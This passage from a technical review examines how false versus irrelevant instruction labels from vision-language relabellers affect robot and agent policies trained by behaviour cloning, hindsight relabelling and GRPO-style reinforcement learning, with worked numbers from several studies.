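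Suppose the data include 100 more episodes that end at the handle and are truthfully labelled "go to the door". If each influences "open the door" a fifth as much as an episode carrying that label, together they add the equivalent of 20 stops. The probability of pulling then falls from 40 in 50 to 40 in 70, or 57%. With enough data and capacity, the network could instead learn from the contrast between the two instructions. *CAST* (2025) attributes VLAs' difficulty with fine-grained commands partly to a shortage of such contrasts, because existing datasets contain too few different tasks for similar observations. It uses VLMs to add alternative instructions and actions for the scenes already in the data.

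In the extreme case, the policy ignores the instruction and acts on the scene alone. A false description then does no more harm than an irrelevant one, because the policy learns the same actions from the episode whatever the label. Some current policies come close to ignoring the instruction on some tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four robot policies with corrupted instructions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, replacing the nouns in the instructions had only a limited effect on two vision-language-action models in three groups of tasks, but a larger effect in LIBERO-Goal.

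The same pattern appears when the corruption is in the training data. Holk and colleagues paired 30% of the LIBERO demonstrations with wrong instructions, then trained policies with and without the episodes their detector flagged. They also built CF-Object, a harder version of LIBERO-Object that keeps a familiar scene but asks for a different object from the one that usually goes with it.

| Test | Success when trained on all episodes | Success with flagged episodes removed |
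|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| CF-Object | 15.0% | 30.9% |

Only the gains on LIBERO-Goal and CF-Object clearly exceed the variation between training runs. On LIBERO-Object, a policy whose training data contained 30% wrong instructions succeeded 86% of the time, apparently because the scene alone revealed the task. On CF-Object, the scene doesn't reveal the task. The policy trained on all the data grasped the requested object in 28.3% of trials there and the object suggested by the scene in 40.3%. The policy trained after data was removed grasped the requested object in 41.4% of trials and the suggested one in 14.3%.

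An ordinary test can miss the harm from false labels if the policy can guess the task from the scene. The experiment doesn't measure the full harm, because it includes no policy trained on entirely correct labels. Holk and colleagues injected both systematic errors and errors between similar episodes, but they don't report policy success for each type, so we can't tell which was worse.

### A theory in which the teacher defines success

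Misra and colleagues prove that an agent can learn efficiently from descriptions alone, given a teacher whose descriptions fit the agent's responses. Let $P(g\,|\,y,s)$ be the probability that the teacher describes response *y* in situation *s* with instruction *g*. The agent's regret after *R* rounds is

$$\text{Reg}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{R}\Bigl(\max_{y} P(g_t\,|\,y,s_t) - P(g_t\,|\,y_t,s_t)\Bigr).$$

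Each term in the regret compares the agent's response with the one the teacher would be most likely to describe with the original instruction. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Without further assumptions, learning can be impractically slow. For any algorithm, there is a problem with *K* possible responses on which expected regret over *R* rounds is at least proportional to $\sqrt{KR}$. The number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret is therefore at least proportional to *K*. In the problems that prove this, one response is slightly more likely than the others to earn a particular description, and the agent has to find it. If each response is a trajectory of 20 steps with four possible actions per step, *K* is about a trillion.

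To avoid this, Misra and colleagues assume that a small number of features explain the teacher's descriptions. The probability of a description is the inner product of two *d*-dimensional vectors, one for the instruction and one for the response in its situation. The agent is given the response vectors and must learn the function that produces the instruction vectors, which comes from a known class. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates how likely the teacher is to give each response the required description, adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, and picks the response with the highest total. Its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{R}$ and depends on *d*, but not on the number of responses.

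A teacher's false descriptions change the best response only if they are common enough. Suppose the teacher describes 60% of real openings as "open the door" and the rest with other true sentences, but also describes 70% of the episodes that stop at the handle as "open the door". Under this definition, the best response is to stop at the handle, and an agent with zero regret would never open the door. If the false rate were 50%, the best response would be to open it.

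The criterion used by Misra and colleagues tolerates some errors better than behaviour cloning does. Behaviour cloning fits the probability of a response given the label, which depends on how often the agent produced each response. Misra and colleagues instead use the probability of the label given the response, which doesn't depend on that frequency. If the agent opens the door in 5% of episodes, the relabeller with 90% detection and 10% false reports produces mostly false "open the door" labels, so a cloned policy may learn to stop. But the label is still nine times as likely after a real opening as after another episode, so opening the door remains the best response under the regret formula.

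To gain this advantage, the agent has to model the teacher and then search through the possible responses. Misra and colleagues leave searching very large sets of responses to future work. In their two small experiments, LORIL's regret was 12.3% and 4.8% lower than that of the next-best method. In the second experiment, the agent selected an image and the teacher filled in sentence templates with the object's type and colour, so the experiment did not test what happens when a teacher makes false claims.

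### Where false labels enter the bound for Hindsight Supervised Learning

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the trained policy with an expert rather than with the teacher's preferences. Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, trains a small language model as an agent in text-based environments. A larger model reads each of the agent's trajectories and lists every goal the agent achieved, including goals nobody asked for. The agent then learns to imitate the part of the trajectory leading up to each goal, along with ordinary expert demonstrations.

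The analysis introduces a "hindsight expert", $\pi_H$, which acts as the agent did in the episodes that reached a goal according to the relabelling model. It measures the gap Δ between the trained policy and the true expert, averaged over the situations the policy meets. The gap is 0 if they choose every action with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. The appendix derives the bound

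$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 L_E} + C_T\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\tfrac12 L_H} + C_T\,\delta_E, \qquad C_T = 2(T-1).$$

$L_E$ measures how badly the policy fits the expert demonstrations, and $L_H$ how badly it fits the relabelled ones. *T* is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The coverage ratio κ is large when the expert often meets situations that the relabelled data rarely contain. The last term, $\delta_E$, is the average distance between the hindsight expert and the true expert. (The main text gives a version with a simpler first term, which drops a constant of 1/4.)

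Relabelling errors fall into $\delta_E$, because the relabelling model's judgement defines the hindsight expert. If the agent acts like the expert whenever it really succeeds, the distance at a given state is

$$(1-q)\times\text{the distance between }\pi_{\text{other}}\text{ and the expert}.$$

For the door handle with 40 openings and 10 stops, this is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Fitting the relabelled data perfectly reduces $L_H$ to zero but leaves $\delta_E$ unchanged. False labels may also affect κ by changing which situations appear under an instruction.

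Li and colleagues add the corollary that if two policies fit the expert demonstrations equally well, the one that fits the relabelled data better has the smaller upper bound on its distance from the expert. This is true even if many of the labels are false, since $\delta_E$ is the same for both policies. But the policy with the smaller bound can still be further from the expert.

The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting performance. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text, episodes last up to 40 steps, so $C_T$ is 78. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information once $\delta_E$ is above about 1.3%.

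### What masking repairs

An episode with a true label can still contain poor actions. An agent may open several cupboards, walk back and forth, and eventually put a mug in the fridge. The label "put a mug in the fridge" is correct, but imitating the whole episode would also teach the policy to wander. Li and colleagues therefore ask the relabelling model which actions were relevant to the goal, and leave the others out of the training loss. The policy still receives the irrelevant steps as input, as part of the history, but doesn't learn to repeat them.

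With 800 expert demonstrations, masking accounted for nearly all of the improvement on ALFWorld:

| Training data and method | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| With relabelled episodes, no masking | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| With relabelled episodes and masking | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Masking mattered less with the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations. In that setting, removing the mask lowered success from 93.6% to 87.1% in familiar rooms and from 97.8% to 90.3% in new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent wanders more, which leaves more for the mask to remove.

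Masking takes the goal as given, so it cannot correct a false one. In one episode, the agent picked up a tomato, went to the fridge and cooled the tomato, but never put it in the fridge. The relabelling model still labelled the episode "put a cool tomato in fridge" and marked all three steps as relevant. They are steps towards that goal, but the final action is missing, and a mask can only delete actions. None of the permitted goals described cooling an object without placing it somewhere, so the correct response was to give these steps no label.

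This error may do little harm. The training example ends at the supposed success, so it contains three correct actions and no wrong action after them. The door example was worse because its data included the stop. If an agent has to announce when it has finished, a false label on an incomplete episode would likewise teach it to do so too early.

If the label names the wrong object, such as a tomato when the agent cooled a potato, the agent's actions are wrong for that label from the start. The relevance prompt instructs the model to mark actions involving the wrong object as irrelevant, which might remove most of the episode. That would prevent some damage, but it would effectively discard the example, and it depends on the same model detecting its own mistake.

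Li and colleagues also sample some episodes more often than others, which can make a false label more influential. An episode with *n* relevant actions out of *T* gets a weight of $(n/T)^{0.8}\,n$. For a ten-step episode, the weight is 10 if every action is relevant and about 1.9 if four are. The formula favours long, efficient solutions but does not depend on whether the agent reached the goal, so an episode with a false goal gets the full weight if that goal makes every step look relevant.

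### The measured label accuracy and results

Li and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen relabelled demonstrations from ALFWorld by hand and found 180 (90%) correct, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. This figure excludes trajectories that the method discarded because the relabelling model found no meaningful goal, so it is closer to label precision than to accuracy over all trajectories.

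Several features of the set-up make accurate labels more likely. The environment reports the result of every action in words, and the prompt instructs the model to use these reports to decide whether an action had any effect. The prompt also lists a few goal templates and states that a trajectory may achieve none of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended environments may not offer such a list.

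Across three training runs with the full set of demonstrations, the method raised average success on ALFWorld from 79.5% to 93.6% in familiar rooms and from 75.9% to 96.3% in new ones. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5. In a single run on PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting task, success rose from 70.0% to 75.1%.

These gains show that a policy can benefit from relabelled data in which about one label in ten is false. The expert demonstrations probably help limit the damage, because they carry 70% of the weight in the training loss. If the remaining 30% were spread evenly over the relabelled episodes, those with false labels would carry about 3% of the total weight.

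Missing data, rather than false labels, may explain why the agent did worst on one type of goal. With 800 demonstrations, it succeeded at examining an object under a lamp only 55% of the time. Such goals made up less than 5% of the relabelled set because the agent rarely achieved them by accident. Li and colleagues did not retrain the agent with the false labels corrected or replaced by irrelevant ones, so their results cannot show how much false labels hurt performance compared with missing ones.

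## An experiment comparing false labels with irrelevant ones

Testing whether false labels do more harm than irrelevant ones requires agents that learn from the same episodes with different descriptions. Sumers and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, using one VLM with two prompts. The agent that learned from the much more accurate descriptions followed fewer instructions than the agent that learned from the other prompt's descriptions.

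### Ten objects in a simulated home

The experiment took place in Playhouse, a simulated 3D home. The agent was in a room with a banana, a pear, a carrot, a car, a plane, a racket, a basketball, a book, a chair and a table, and had to lift the one named in the instruction. An episode ended after 120 seconds or as soon as the agent lifted any object, so the agent couldn't correct a wrong choice.

The agent had to start out able to lift things but without having learned their names. Sumers and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people, after removing every episode that mentioned one of the ten objects. They then instructed it to "Lift an object" in about 10,000 episodes and discarded the roughly 3% in which it lifted nothing.

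To relabel the rest, the researchers showed Flamingo the last frame of each episode and asked what the object was. They put "Lift a" in front of its answer and used the result as the new instruction, even if it was ungrammatical. About 400 episodes got instructions like "Lift a it is a cube that is a child of the camera", apparently because the simulator draws a cube around objects.

A second round of behaviour cloning then trained the agent on the last five seconds of each episode, paired with the new instruction. In early trials, using whole episodes had given only slightly better results and needed far more computation. Each retrained agent attempted 10,000 test episodes with instructions such as "Lift a car". Lifting objects at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

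| Labels used for retraining | Label accuracy | Instruction-following success |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | – | 7.1% |
| True labels from the simulator | 100% | 97.9% |
| Flamingo, zero-shot prompt | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Flamingo, few-shot prompt | 77.2% | 52.9% |

The original agent didn't know the names. The agent with true labels learned them, so the episodes were sufficient to teach them. The other two agents did worse because of their labels.

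### Why the more accurate labels did worse

The zero-shot prompt consisted of the image and the question. The few-shot prompt added 32 worked examples before these, three or four for each object, which showed Flamingo that the expected answer was one of ten names.

The examples made the most difference when Flamingo couldn't make out what the agent was holding. Without them, it often described some other feature of the picture. For instance, the simulator marks a grasp with a yellow ray, and Flamingo called one such scene "a laser sword". With the examples, it guessed one of the ten names, often that of an object in the background.

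Zero-shot errors were therefore often irrelevant labels, while few-shot errors were almost always false labels that named another object in the test. No test instruction asks for a laser sword, so a label that names one doesn't teach the agent anything about what "chair" means. But if the agent lifts a racket in front of a chair and the label is "Lift a chair", the episode teaches it to lift rackets when someone asks for a chair.

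The wording should have favoured the few-shot agent, because its labels nearly always used the same names as the test instructions. The zero-shot agent learned from phrases like "Lift a it is a banana" but still did better. With 10,000 test episodes per agent, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the gap of 11.5 points is too large to be due to chance in the test episodes. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

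The few-shot set had more correct labels as well as more false ones, so the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. A cleaner experiment would replace only the false few-shot labels with irrelevant ones and train the agent again.

### Dropping the least confident half

Sumers and colleagues came close to running that experiment. They used the confidence scores that come with Flamingo's answers to discard the least confident half of each label set, then retrained the agents on the rest.

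| Label set | Success with all labels | Success with the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Few-shot | 52.9% | 78.6% |

This is stronger evidence that false labels do harm than the comparison of prompts. Of every 100 few-shot labels, about 77 were correct and 23 were wrong. Discarding 50 must therefore have removed at least 27 correct labels, yet success rose by almost 26 percentage points. The agent with true labels learned from all the episodes and succeeded 97.9% of the time, so the discarded episodes were probably not harmful for some other reason, such as a poor view of the object.

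The filter worked because few-shot Flamingo was well calibrated. Nearly all its correct labels had high confidence, and its wrong ones tended to have low confidence. The same filter raised the precision of the zero-shot labels only slightly. One likely reason is that a free-form answer can be phrased in many ways. Flamingo produced "a basketball" 875 times, "it is a basketball" 480 times and "its a basketball" 152 times. If the confidence score reflects the probability of the exact words, a low score may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the object.

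The few-shot prompt therefore gave worse labels than the alternative before filtering, but better ones afterwards. A relabeller that guesses can still be useful if we can use its confidence to tell which answers are guesses.

The results also suggest that a general shortage of correct labels didn't hold back the zero-shot agent. Its data contained about 6,000 correct labels, more than the roughly 5,500 labels in the entire filtered few-shot set. It may still have lacked correct labels for particular objects. In a sample of about 300 episodes, zero-shot Flamingo named the basketball correctly all 47 times, but recognised only 11% of 27 books and 14% of 28 carrots.

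### Precision and accuracy in the regression

To separate the effects of accuracy and precision, Sumers and colleagues fitted a regression to 40 data points, one for each of the ten objects under each of the four label sets (zero-shot and few-shot, with and without the filter). The model also allowed some objects to be harder than others. For an average object, the fitted line is

$$\text{success} \approx -0.70 + 1.44 \times \text{precision} + 0.16 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

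Precision, accuracy and success are all measured as fractions between 0 and 1. An increase of ten percentage points in precision is associated with about 14 more points of success when accuracy is held constant, while the same increase in accuracy is associated with fewer than two when precision is held constant.

The paper is inconsistent about the name of the weaker predictor. It lists the predictors as precision and recall in one sentence, but reports results for precision and accuracy in the next sentence and in the full table of coefficients. Recall and accuracy are probably the same number here. For a single object such as the car, precision is the share of "car" labels that are true. Accuracy is the number of correct "car" labels divided by the number of episodes in which the agent lifted the car, which is usually called recall.

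The formula gives a rough estimate of how many zero-shot labels were correct, false and irrelevant. An accuracy of 54.7% and a success rate of 64.4% imply an average precision of about 87%. If the whole set had similar precision, about 55 of every 100 labels were correct, 8 were false and 37 were irrelevant. The few-shot prompt added about 22 correct labels and 15 false ones per 100, and the success rate fell.

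The choice between hypothetical relabellers A and B involved almost the same trade-off, since A produces 20 more correct labels than B but also 15 more false ones. The formula predicts 58% success for an agent trained on A's labels and 73% for one trained on B's.

These predictions are rough. The 40 points come from only four label sets, two of which are subsets of the other two. The points for different objects also depend on each other. If Flamingo calls a racket a car, the same mistake lowers accuracy for the racket and precision for the car. The standard errors (0.13 for precision and 0.05 for accuracy) are therefore probably too small. The line is also inaccurate outside the range of the data. It predicts a 90% success rate with perfect labels, but the measured rate was 97.9%, and it predicts a negative success rate when precision and accuracy are both below about 44%.

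The small coefficient for accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With about 1,000 episodes per object, the agent could lose many correct labels and still have enough to learn from. If it had lifted each object only 20 times, each irrelevant label would have removed a larger share of what it could learn about that object.

### Success fell further than a simple mixture predicts

Almost every few-shot label named one of the ten objects, so the precision of the set was close to its accuracy of 77%. A policy that samples from the mixture of true and false examples should then lift the right object about 77% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely action could do better. The few-shot agent succeeded 52.9% of the time, 45 percentage points below the agent trained on true labels, although only 23% of the few-shot labels were false.

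Uneven errors across objects could explain part of this. Overall precision weights every label equally, while the average success rate weights every object roughly equally. For example, suppose the agent lifts each of the ten objects 1,000 times. The relabeller mislabels every book and carrot, spreading those 2,000 labels evenly over the other eight names. It also labels 300 lifts of the other objects "book" or "carrot". That leaves 7,700 correct labels out of 10,000, or 77%.

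Each of the other eight names then has about 963 true labels and 250 false ones, a precision of 79%. "Book" and "carrot" have a precision of zero. The average precision over the ten names is 64%, which is also the expected success rate of a policy that samples its actions.

That is still 11 points above the measured result, and the regression suggests that the real labels were less uneven than this. Solving the formula with the few-shot agent's success and accuracy gives an average precision of about 77% across the ten objects, almost the same as the overall figure. With an average of 64%, the formula would have predicted success of about 34%. So uneven errors probably explain little of the gap.

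The agent's position in falsely labelled episodes may matter more. The training data covered only the last five seconds of each episode, when the agent was usually close to the object it was about to lift. Correct "Lift a car" episodes therefore mostly show the agent beside the car. When a "Lift a car" episode shows the agent right beside the racket, the agent usually goes on to lift the racket, so very few of these labels are true, even if 77% of all "car" labels are.

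An agent trained on false labels has learned to stop and lift objects other than the one named, and it may pass close to several of them on its way to the car. A single wrong lift ends the episode, so a few such encounters could push the success rate well below the overall label precision. Irrelevant labels wouldn't have this effect, because an episode labelled "Lift a laser sword" adds no example of what to do beside a racket when the instruction names a car.

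Sumers and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to compare how often each agent passes close to a wrong object and how often it then lifts that object. Confusion between similar instructions or variation between training runs could also contribute.

### When the wrong answers are already false labels

In two other experiments from the same paper, nearly every possible answer named a category in the test. Few-shot prompting had the opposite effect in one of them.

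The agent had to learn "Lift a food" and "Lift a toy", using five objects of each kind. When asked whether each object was food or a toy, zero-shot Flamingo answered "its a toy" or "it is a toy" 87% of the time, because it recognised that the rendered fruit and vegetables were toy food. For this task, calling a banana a toy is a false label. The retrained agent succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 46.0% before relabelling and about 50% for random choice.

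Success rose to 73.3% with six worked examples and 82.8% with twelve, but reached only about 85% with more. The twelve examples covered just four of the ten objects, so Flamingo had correctly extended the categories to most of the others.

Few-shot prompting replaced false labels with correct ones here, but in the object-name experiment it also turned irrelevant labels into false ones. Whether few-shot prompting helps or harms depends on which errors it removes and which it introduces.

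In the other experiment, Flamingo had to judge whether a fictional user, John Doe, would like each object. The researchers turned each answer into "an object John Doe likes" or "an object John Doe hates", so any mistake produced a false label. They compared arbitrary preferences with ones that followed the division between food and toys.

| John Doe's preferences | Label accuracy, measured on the five toys | Instruction-following success |
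|---|---|---|
| Likes food, dislikes toys | 91% | 76.7% |
| Likes an arbitrary mix of both | 71% | 64.2% |

Success was again below label accuracy, though the two columns aren't directly comparable because the accuracy figures leave out the food. Under the arbitrary preferences, Flamingo labelled 94% of the dice episodes correctly but only 46% of the car episodes. John Doe dislikes cars under these preferences, but most car episodes taught the agent that he likes them.

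### Every episode contained a real lift

These false labels could give the wrong object, colour or preference, but they all described a lift that really took place. The researchers had discarded the episodes in which the agent lifted nothing, and the agent could already lift before the experiment began.

An invented action might do more damage than a misnamed object. An episode in which a racket is labeled a car still shows the agent how to approach and lift an object, but an episode labeled "open the door" in which the robot stops at the handle contains no example of opening anything. An invented action could also do less damage if the recording ends before the robot does anything wrong, as with the tomato that never reached the fridge. The lifting experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

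Labelling was also unusually easy to study in this task because the final frame alone was enough to identify the object. Sumers and colleagues leave tasks that need several frames or a full video to future work. They used only one VLM, Flamingo, in the agent's training, and it isn't publicly available, so an exact replication would be difficult. Newer models probably misname objects less often, but a false name would still have the same effect on the agent.

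The "irrelevant" category also mixes true and false labels. Some are true but unexpectedly worded, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket. Others, such as "a bottle of beer", are false whichever of the ten objects the agent has lifted. The experiment therefore compares labels that name the wrong tested object with labels that name no tested object. It doesn't show whether an irrelevant label does more harm when it is false.

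### Later tests of the same idea

*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) includes a related comparison in a robot kitchen. When its labelling system, NILS, can't identify what a robot has done, it sometimes generates several possible instructions. The researchers trained one policy without these ambiguous episodes and another with each ambiguous episode included once per suggested instruction. The policy trained without them was competitive with one trained on human labels, while including them made performance worse.

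This agrees with the lifting result, and the labels described a wider range of actions. But the test is less direct, because some of the alternative instructions may have been true and repeating the ambiguous episodes gave them more weight than the other episodes.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the option of answering that the robot had accomplished nothing. Episodes in which it stayed idle or touched nothing were then treated as examples of success, and the policy learned more slowly. Leaving out the label was again better than using a false one, though here the false labels described actions.

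The 2026 experiments by Holk and colleagues also show that removing false labels can help, but they included no policies trained on irrelevant labels. None of these later studies repeats the full comparison with newer models.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) evaluates language models that judge whether a software agent completed a task on the web. It uses precision as its main measure for the same reason. A failed attempt that the judge accepts enters the training data as a success, which is worse than losing a successful attempt that the judge rejects. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was between 61% and 65%, depending on which inputs it received, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. The benchmark doesn't measure how much training on those failures would harm an agent.

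Precision also depends on what counts as a correct label. *CAST* used a VLM to describe the paths of navigation robots, and the data improved the policies even though only about 60% of the hindsight descriptions were accurate. The VLM was good at recognising landmarks and describing the robot's behaviour, but often got the relation between the robot's movement and the scene wrong. For example, one description was "Move along the pathway toward the building" when the robot had left the path to reach the building. A yes-or-no check marks the whole description as false, but the episode is still a correct example of moving toward a building. Flamingo's false labels contained nothing correct about which object to lift, so a label precision of 60% could be much less harmful in navigation than in the lifting task.

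## What false descriptions do in reinforcement learning

In behaviour cloning, a false description does harm as soon as it enters the data, because the policy copies whatever actions come with it. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeats actions that earned a reward, so someone or something must first decide whether the episode deserves a reward under its new instruction. If the relabeller writes "open the door" and the reward function wrongly rewards the episode, the agent learns to repeat actions that left the door shut.

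Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *ETHER*, separate these two decisions. The relabelling function *m* supplies the new goal, and the goal's test, which they call the predicate function *f*, recalculates the reward at every step of the replay:

$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}, g').$$

Here $g'$ is the new goal and $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action. A false reward therefore requires two errors: the episode didn't reach the new goal, and the predicate function counts it as reached anyway.

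Replay can yield more reward even when both functions are wrong. Denamganaï and colleagues point out that if we trained both functions to maximise replayed reward, a predicate function that accepts everything would score perfectly. The agent would learn nothing from it, because every action would earn the same reward.

### How an unearned reward spreads

Many algorithms learn a value function, $Q(s,a,g)$, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* under goal *g*. The best possible values satisfy

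$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. Each value depends on the values of the states that follow, so a reward at the end of an episode also raises the value of the steps leading up to it.

Suppose the robot stops at the door handle, the relabeller writes "open the door", and the predicate function accepts the episode and ends it with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the action that earned the reward has a value of 1, an action 10 steps earlier has 0.60, and one 20 steps earlier has 0.36. Some of this value also spreads to any other episode that passes through the same states under "open the door", even if that episode's label is true.

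A false reward can also beat a real one by arriving sooner. Suppose opening the door takes ten more steps once the robot reaches the handle. Starting to pull then has a value of 0.60, even if pulling always works. The value of stopping is the share of stops that the predicate function accepts, so the agent will pull if the function accepts 50% of them but stop if it accepts 70%.

Reliable rewards from real attempts can correct this. Andrychowicz and colleagues also replay episodes with their original goals and rewards. If the agent is trying to open the door but stops at the handle and receives no reward, it lowers its estimate of the value of stopping there. An agent whose only rewards come from the faulty predicate function gets no such correction.

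### One wrong reward in a group of eight

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a learned value function. The policy attempts the same instruction several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt, or rollout, with the others in its group. The advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

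A positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards are binary, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{\text{failures}/\text{successes}}$. Each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{\text{successes}/\text{failures}}$.

For a group of eight rollouts with two real successes, the advantages are:

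| Rewards | Correctly judged successes | Misjudged rollout | Correctly judged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| One failure wrongly accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One success wrongly rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The wrongly accepted failure rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the real successes fall from +1.73 to +1.29. The algorithm therefore reinforces the failure as strongly as each real success.

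In this group, one wrong rejection weakens learning more than one wrong acceptance. The advantages of the two real successes add up to 3.46 when every reward is correct, 2.58 after the wrong acceptance and 2.27 after the wrong rejection. But there are three times as many failures as successes, so equal error rates would produce three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections.

Accepting a failure becomes more harmful than rejecting a success when the policy almost never succeeds. If all eight rollouts fail and earn zero, they all have an advantage of zero, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) calls such a group degenerate. If the reward function accepts one of these failures, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the whole update favours a failed rollout. If only one rollout succeeds and the reward function rejects it, the group becomes degenerate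 and the policy learns nothing from the success.

### How Learning from Hindsight assigns rewards

Learning from Hindsight, the method that Xu and colleagues developed for vision-language-action models, adds relabelling to GRPO to recover something from groups that would otherwise be degenerate. It uses one VLM to write instructions and to judge rollouts:

1. The policy attempts the original instruction eight times in simulation, or four times on a physical robot. The simulator or a person scores each rollout.
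2. If the group's mean reward is below 0.8, the method picks one failed rollout at random.
3. The VLM receives the video from a fixed camera and a list of objects in the scene. It writes an instruction for what the robot did or answers "Nothing".
4. In a separate query, the VLM judges every rollout in the group against the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
5. The policy trains on the original group and the relabelled group together.

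All the rollouts need the same new instruction because GRPO compares their rewards. If each had its own instruction, a rollout might get a high reward only because its instruction was easier.

The first query includes a contact check because models tend to mistake an approach for a completed action. Before claiming that the robot touched something, the VLM must check whether the gripper closed around the object or pressed against it, whether the object moved, and whether its shadow changed. If none of these happened, it must answer "Nothing".

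The prompt also contains the original instruction, which could act as a hint, but the prompt warns that the robot may have failed or done something else. If the VLM repeats the original instruction, the method discards the VLM's judgement and keeps the reward from the simulator or person. The VLM therefore can't turn a failed attempt at the original task into a success just by copying the instruction.

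For the reward query, the VLM describes the first and last frames, lists what moved, and checks each part of the instruction. The prompt warns against treating a plausible story as evidence. An object on top of a container doesn't count as inside it, and the VLM should answer "unsure" if it can't see where the object ended up.

Training then has to account for the fact that the policy produced the rollouts while following a different instruction. The exact correction multiplies the ratio of action probabilities under the new and old instructions over every step so far. These products became useless over long episodes, with a median of about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues instead use the ratio for the current step only:

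$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,o_t,g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\,|\,o_t,g)}.$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $g$ the original instruction and $g'$ the new one. This introduces some bias, but the median ratio was 0.94, so a typical action was almost equally likely under either instruction.

The policy maximises the combined objective

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\min(L_{\text{hindsight}},c).$$

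$L_{\text{GRPO}}$ comes from the original instruction and $L_{\text{hindsight}}$ from the new one, and λ sets the weight of the relabelled data. The cap *c* is near the 85th percentile of the hindsight objectives from early training. Once the hindsight objective exceeds *c*, the second term is constant and no longer changes the policy. This prevents a few extreme batches from dominating training, but the cap applies regardless of whether the label is true.

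### When an invented instruction does little harm

Xu and colleagues give an example of a hallucination in which the VLM relabelled a rollout as pouring a wine bottle's contents into a bowl, when the original instruction was to put the bottle in the bowl. If the reward query rejects all eight rollouts for the false instruction, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. The policy then learns nothing useful from the group, but nothing wrong either, whereas behaviour cloning would have trained it to copy the episode in response to the false instruction.

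The new instruction can be useful even if it is false of the rollout that prompted it. Suppose the relabeller writes "open the door" after watching a robot stop at the handle, but in another rollout in the same group the robot did open the door. An accurate reward query will mark the first rollout as a failure and the second as a success, so the agent still learns correctly from the false description.

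Accepting all eight rollouts would also produce zero advantages, even if all eight had failed. The harm comes from accepting some failures and rejecting others, because the policy then learns whatever distinguishes the accepted ones.

The "unsure" option reduces this harm in some groups but not in others. In a group with two "yes" answers, one "unsure" and five "no" answers, the "unsure" rollout has an advantage of +0.44, compared with +1.29 if the VLM had answered "yes". But if the other seven answers are all "no", the "unsure" rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would with a "yes", because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the smaller reward. The training software discards groups with very low average rewards, which may remove some of these cases.

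Separate queries offer less protection when the same model answers both. Suppose the VLM invents 100 instructions. If the reward query's mistakes were unrelated to the first query's, it might accept 10 of them. If the same misleading camera angle caused the errors in both queries, it might accept 70. The second prompt calls for a more careful comparison, which may help, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often it accepts an invented instruction.

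A different model won't necessarily make independent mistakes either. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. One study estimated that nine leading judge models together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### What Learning from Hindsight achieved

Xu and colleagues tested Learning from Hindsight on LIBERO-PRO, which keeps familiar simulated scenes but changes the tasks. For example, the robot may have to move a different object or put it somewhere new. They used four suites of ten tasks and ran each method with four random seeds. Learning from Hindsight reached GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. Learning from Hindsight could use 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% for GRPO.

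It also did better than GRPO with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores progress on the original instruction. The researchers then changed parts of the method to find out where the improvement came from:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the original instruction and keep its rewards | Little improvement over GRPO |
| Keep the original instruction but let the VLM assign rewards | Little improvement over GRPO |
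| Assign random rewards | Little improvement over GRPO |
| Remove the list of objects | Smaller gain than the full method |
| Remove the "Nothing" option | Smaller gain than the full method |
| Remove the "unsure" option | Smaller gain than the full method |
| Use a VLM with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | Most of the gain remained |

Random rewards also make degenerate groups usable, so their poor result suggests that the policy needs rewards that match the new instruction, rather than just any variation in reward. Removing an abstention option probably adds false rewards, but the researchers didn't count them, so these tests can't show how much damage each false reward causes.

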